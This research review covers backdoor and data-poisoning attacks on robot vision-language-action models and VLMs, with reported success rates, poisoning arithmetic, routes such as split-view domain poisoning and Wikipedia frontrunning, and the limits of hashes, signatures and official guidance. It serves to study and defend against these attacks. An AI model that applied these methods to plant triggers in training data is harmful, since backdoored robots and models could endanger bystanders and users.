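After training, the robot put the cup on the plate in 86.4% of 500 simulated trials with the cup present. Without the cup, it completed its normal task in 95.2% of trials, compared with a published 97.6% for the unpoisoned model. The success rate with the trigger averaged 78.2% across four VLAs and four groups of tasks, ranging from 64.0% to 86.8%.

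The attack relied on more than the five demonstrations. The attacker has full access to the model and carries out the fine-tuning. Huang, Chen and colleagues first adjusted the cup's texture, size and position so that the model paid more attention to the cup and less to the object in the instruction. They then trained separate LoRA matrices on the clean and the poisoned demonstrations, so that the clean data would interfere less with the backdoor, and merged the matrices at the end. The next table shows how much each step matters.

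| Cup | Training | Robot puts the cup on the plate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Separate matrices | 20.4% |
| Optimised | One shared set of matrices | 68.8% |
| Optimised | Separate matrices | 86.4% |

The trigger's design mattered more than the training method, as one would expect from VL-Trojan. The middle row is the closest to what an attacker who can only alter the data could do. That attacker would still need access to a similar model to optimise the cup, and could not control how the developer trains.

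### Diverting a robot and making it finish a task

*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* also compares its attack with BackdoorVLA, a combined-trigger attack from *AttackVLA* (2025). BackdoorVLA puts one part of the trigger in the scene and the other in the instruction, and replaces the robot's movements with a long sequence the attacker chose. *AttackVLA* tests it in simulation and on physical robots. For the comparison, Huang, Chen and colleagues adapted BackdoorVLA to use the same target demonstrations and 1% poisoning rate as their own attack.

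BackdoorVLA made the robot finish the attacker's task in only 14.8% of trials in the main group, but the robot failed at its original task in 87.4%. The robot nearly always moved towards the trigger object and often picked it up, but in many attempts it let go of the object without leaving it stably on the plate.

So a handful of demonstrations can be enough to divert a robot, but teaching it a complete sequence of movements is much harder. A failed diversion could still be dangerous to someone standing next to the robot. The comparison also somewhat favours the newer attack, because Huang, Chen and colleagues trained it from a model already tuned on clean demonstrations of these tasks, but trained BackdoorVLA from a more general model.

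### Why five demonstrations hold many training examples

A VLA gets many training examples from each demonstration. In the experiment with 500 demonstrations, each example was a run of eight consecutive actions, with the instruction and camera images. A hypothetical demonstration of 120 steps contains 113 such runs if they can overlap, so five of these demonstrations would give 565 training examples. The paper does not report the actual number.

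*State Backdoor* (2026) describes another attack on VLAs. Each of its demonstrations consists of a 30-second video, an instruction and the robot arm's position at every timestep. At 20 actions per second, the speed of the robot that Huang, Chen and colleagues used, each demonstration would contain 600 timesteps. The attack poisons 10% of the 100 demonstrations for each task, so the ten poisoned demonstrations would contain about 6,000 timesteps.

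Neighbouring examples show almost the same picture, and all 565 in the calculation come from five recordings of the same action. The model learns less from them than it would from 565 different scenes, but more than it would from five still photographs, so five demonstrations can't be compared directly with the 23 photographs that VL-Trojan needed. This affects the poisoning rate less, because clean demonstrations also contain many examples.

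### Results on a real robot

Huang, Chen and colleagues repeated the attack with a real robot arm and a blue cup. They trained one model on four tasks, with 200 clean and two poisoned demonstrations per task, and ran 20 trials of each task with the cup and 20 without it.

| | Trials out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Unpoisoned model completes its task, no cup | 50 |
| Poisoned model completes its task, no cup | 48 |
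| Poisoned model completes its task, cup present | 8 |
| Poisoned model puts the cup on the plate | 46 |

The attack succeeded in 57.5% of trials overall, ranging from 40% to 70% by task. In another 26 trials, the robot did neither its own task nor the attacker's. The target was the same cup and plate in all four tasks, so two poisoned demonstrations per task amounted to eight demonstrations of one behaviour.

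The robot failed in 32 of 80 trials even without the cup, so a failure with the cup present is not always due to the backdoor. The researchers also don't report how an unpoisoned robot behaves when an extra cup stands in its way. They did check this in simulation, where unpoisoned models never carried out the attacker's task. They did not test new surroundings or object arrangements.

### How poisoned samples get into a tuning set

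Outside an experiment, a data-level attack succeeds only if the poisoned samples enter a tuning set and survive filtering, the developer trains on them, and the trigger later appears in an input. An attacker who releases a finished model, as in the robot study, has to meet only the last condition.

Web data is the easiest route for poisoned data described in *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Large image collections such as COYO-700M are lists of links, and some of the linked web domains have expired. Anyone who buys one of these domains can replace the pictures on it. This is called split-view poisoning because the curator and a later user see different content. According to the guidance, the attack often costs about $1,000 and sometimes as little as $60.

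The second method is frontrunning, or editing a public website shortly before someone saves a copy of it. Wikipedia publishes copies twice a month at known times, and the guidance cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

Both methods suit pretraining better than instruction tuning with a combined trigger. When a dataset is a list of links, the captions are normally in the list, and only the pictures are on the websites. Someone who buys an expired domain could therefore add an image trigger but could not change the caption. A combined trigger also needs an altered instruction and response, so the attacker has to contribute the whole sample. The attacker could be a contractor who writes training data, a volunteer who adds to a public dataset, or a customer who uploads data to a tuning service. For a robot model, the attacker would have to supply complete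 recordings with matching movements.

### From contribution to training

Not every contributed sample ends up in training. If an attacker contributes $M$ samples, a filter lets through a share $s$ of them, and the developer uses a random share $f$ of what is left, the model is trained on about

$$M_{\text{used}} = M \cdot s \cdot f$$

poisoned samples. Suppose an attack needs 23, a filter removes half of the poison, and the developer uses 40% of the remaining data. The attacker then has to contribute 115 samples, five times as many, and each of them is another chance for someone to notice.

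Standard integrity checks block some of these routes but not others. A cryptographic hash is a short code that changes whenever a file changes. If the curator publishes the hash of every picture, users can discard any picture that no longer matches, which stops split-view poisoning. But a hash only shows that a file hasn't changed, so a triplet that was already poisoned when the contributor submitted it will pass the check.

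Digital signatures help more with contributed data. The guidance recommends them for fine-tuning data in particular, and recommends that anyone who revises the data sign the revision. A signature doesn't make a sample safe either, but it lets a developer who finds one poisoned sample identify who supplied it and remove everything else from that person.

Another recommendation is to trust an image-caption pair only if it appears on many websites. That could work for web captions, but it is of little use for instruction tuning, where someone writes each response for one dataset, so even clean samples appear only once.

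The guidance also suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples until the model "forgets" them. The advice comes from a passage about false information, where it makes sense because correct statements contradict false ones. It protects poorly against backdoors, because in experiments by Souly and colleagues, extra clean data hardly changed the number of poisoned samples an attack needed.

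### Who controls the picture and who controls the text

The last stage depends on who supplies each part of the input. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out that attackers often control the image a VLM receives but not the text prompt. The table shows how this applies to three uses.

| Use | Text comes from | Image comes from | What an outsider can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
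| Driving assistant | Passenger or manufacturer | The street | Something visible at the roadside |
| Robot arm | Operator | The workspace | An object on the table, with physical access |
| Moderation of uploaded pictures | The platform's fixed prompt | The person who uploads | The whole picture |

In all three, an outsider whose trigger needs both an image and text has to wait for someone else to write the text. With GLA, the person who paints the graffiti doesn't choose the language of the question. If one question in 200 is in the trigger language, graffiti in view during 10,000 questions would appear together with the text trigger about 50 times, and the attacker couldn't choose in which cars.

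In a country where everyone speaks the trigger language, the text part of the trigger would always be present, so graffiti alone would be enough to trigger a model that needs both parts. A model that has learned only the text part would give the target output for every question, and someone would surely notice before the car went on sale.

Elsewhere, if a model has learned only the text part of a combined trigger, an outsider who supplies just an image can do almost nothing, at least without specially optimising that image. If the trigger is in the image alone, such as the cup, the attacker only needs to place the object. An image-only trigger is therefore usually the most practical kind for an outsider, but experiments on ordinary VLMs have found it harder to plant with few samples.

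### Evidence of real cases

The NSA guidance, the GLA paper and the robot study describe no case of anyone poisoning a multimodal model's tuning data outside research. The guidance takes its figures on web data from 2023 investigations into what attackers could do.

One survey seems to show the opposite, but it is weak evidence about poisoning in general and no evidence about VLMs. DataCentreNews UK reports that 26% of the 3,001 security managers surveyed by the company IO in the United Kingdom and the United States said their organisation had experienced data poisoning within a year. The survey covers AI data in general and relies on what the managers believe happened. A well-made backdoor is hard to detect even for researchers with full access to the model, so it is difficult to see how a quarter of organisations could have identified one. Many of the managers may have meant something broader,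 such as corrupted or unreliable data.

Because backdoors are so hard to detect, the lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring.

### What official guidance asks for

The NSA document appeared in May 2025. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, recommended it in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) to defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Besides using hashes and signatures, the document says, organisations should record where their data come from, look for anomalies before every round of training or fine-tuning, and avoid web-crawled data if they lack the resources to check them. It also says that human reviewers can miss subtle changes that still affect a model, such as hidden watermarks; many image triggers are changes of this kind.

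*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, classifies attacks and defences. It covers poisoning of generative models and discusses where existing defences fall short. NIST plans to update it every year.

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* is voluntary. According to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), developers should document how they obtained public training data, including the web address and the time, because of the risk of poisoning. With this record, a developer who learns that a domain changed hands in March can find every picture downloaded from it since then. The record doesn't help with triplets from a contractor, which have no web address.

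A European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), now builds on the code. Wired-Gov reported in January 2026 that the standard addresses data poisoning and that the government would update the code to match. The British minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) said in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, that a method for assessing whether organisations comply was being developed and that the government was still deciding whether more guidance was needed.

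Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and its partners lists both the model and the training data among the components an attacker could exploit. The NSA document tells organisations that use someone else's model to ask the provider to certify that the training data contained nothing known to be compromised. Dabholkar and colleagues planted backdoors in VLMs by editing the weights directly, without any poisoned data, so even a truthful certificate would not show that a downloaded model is free of backdoors.
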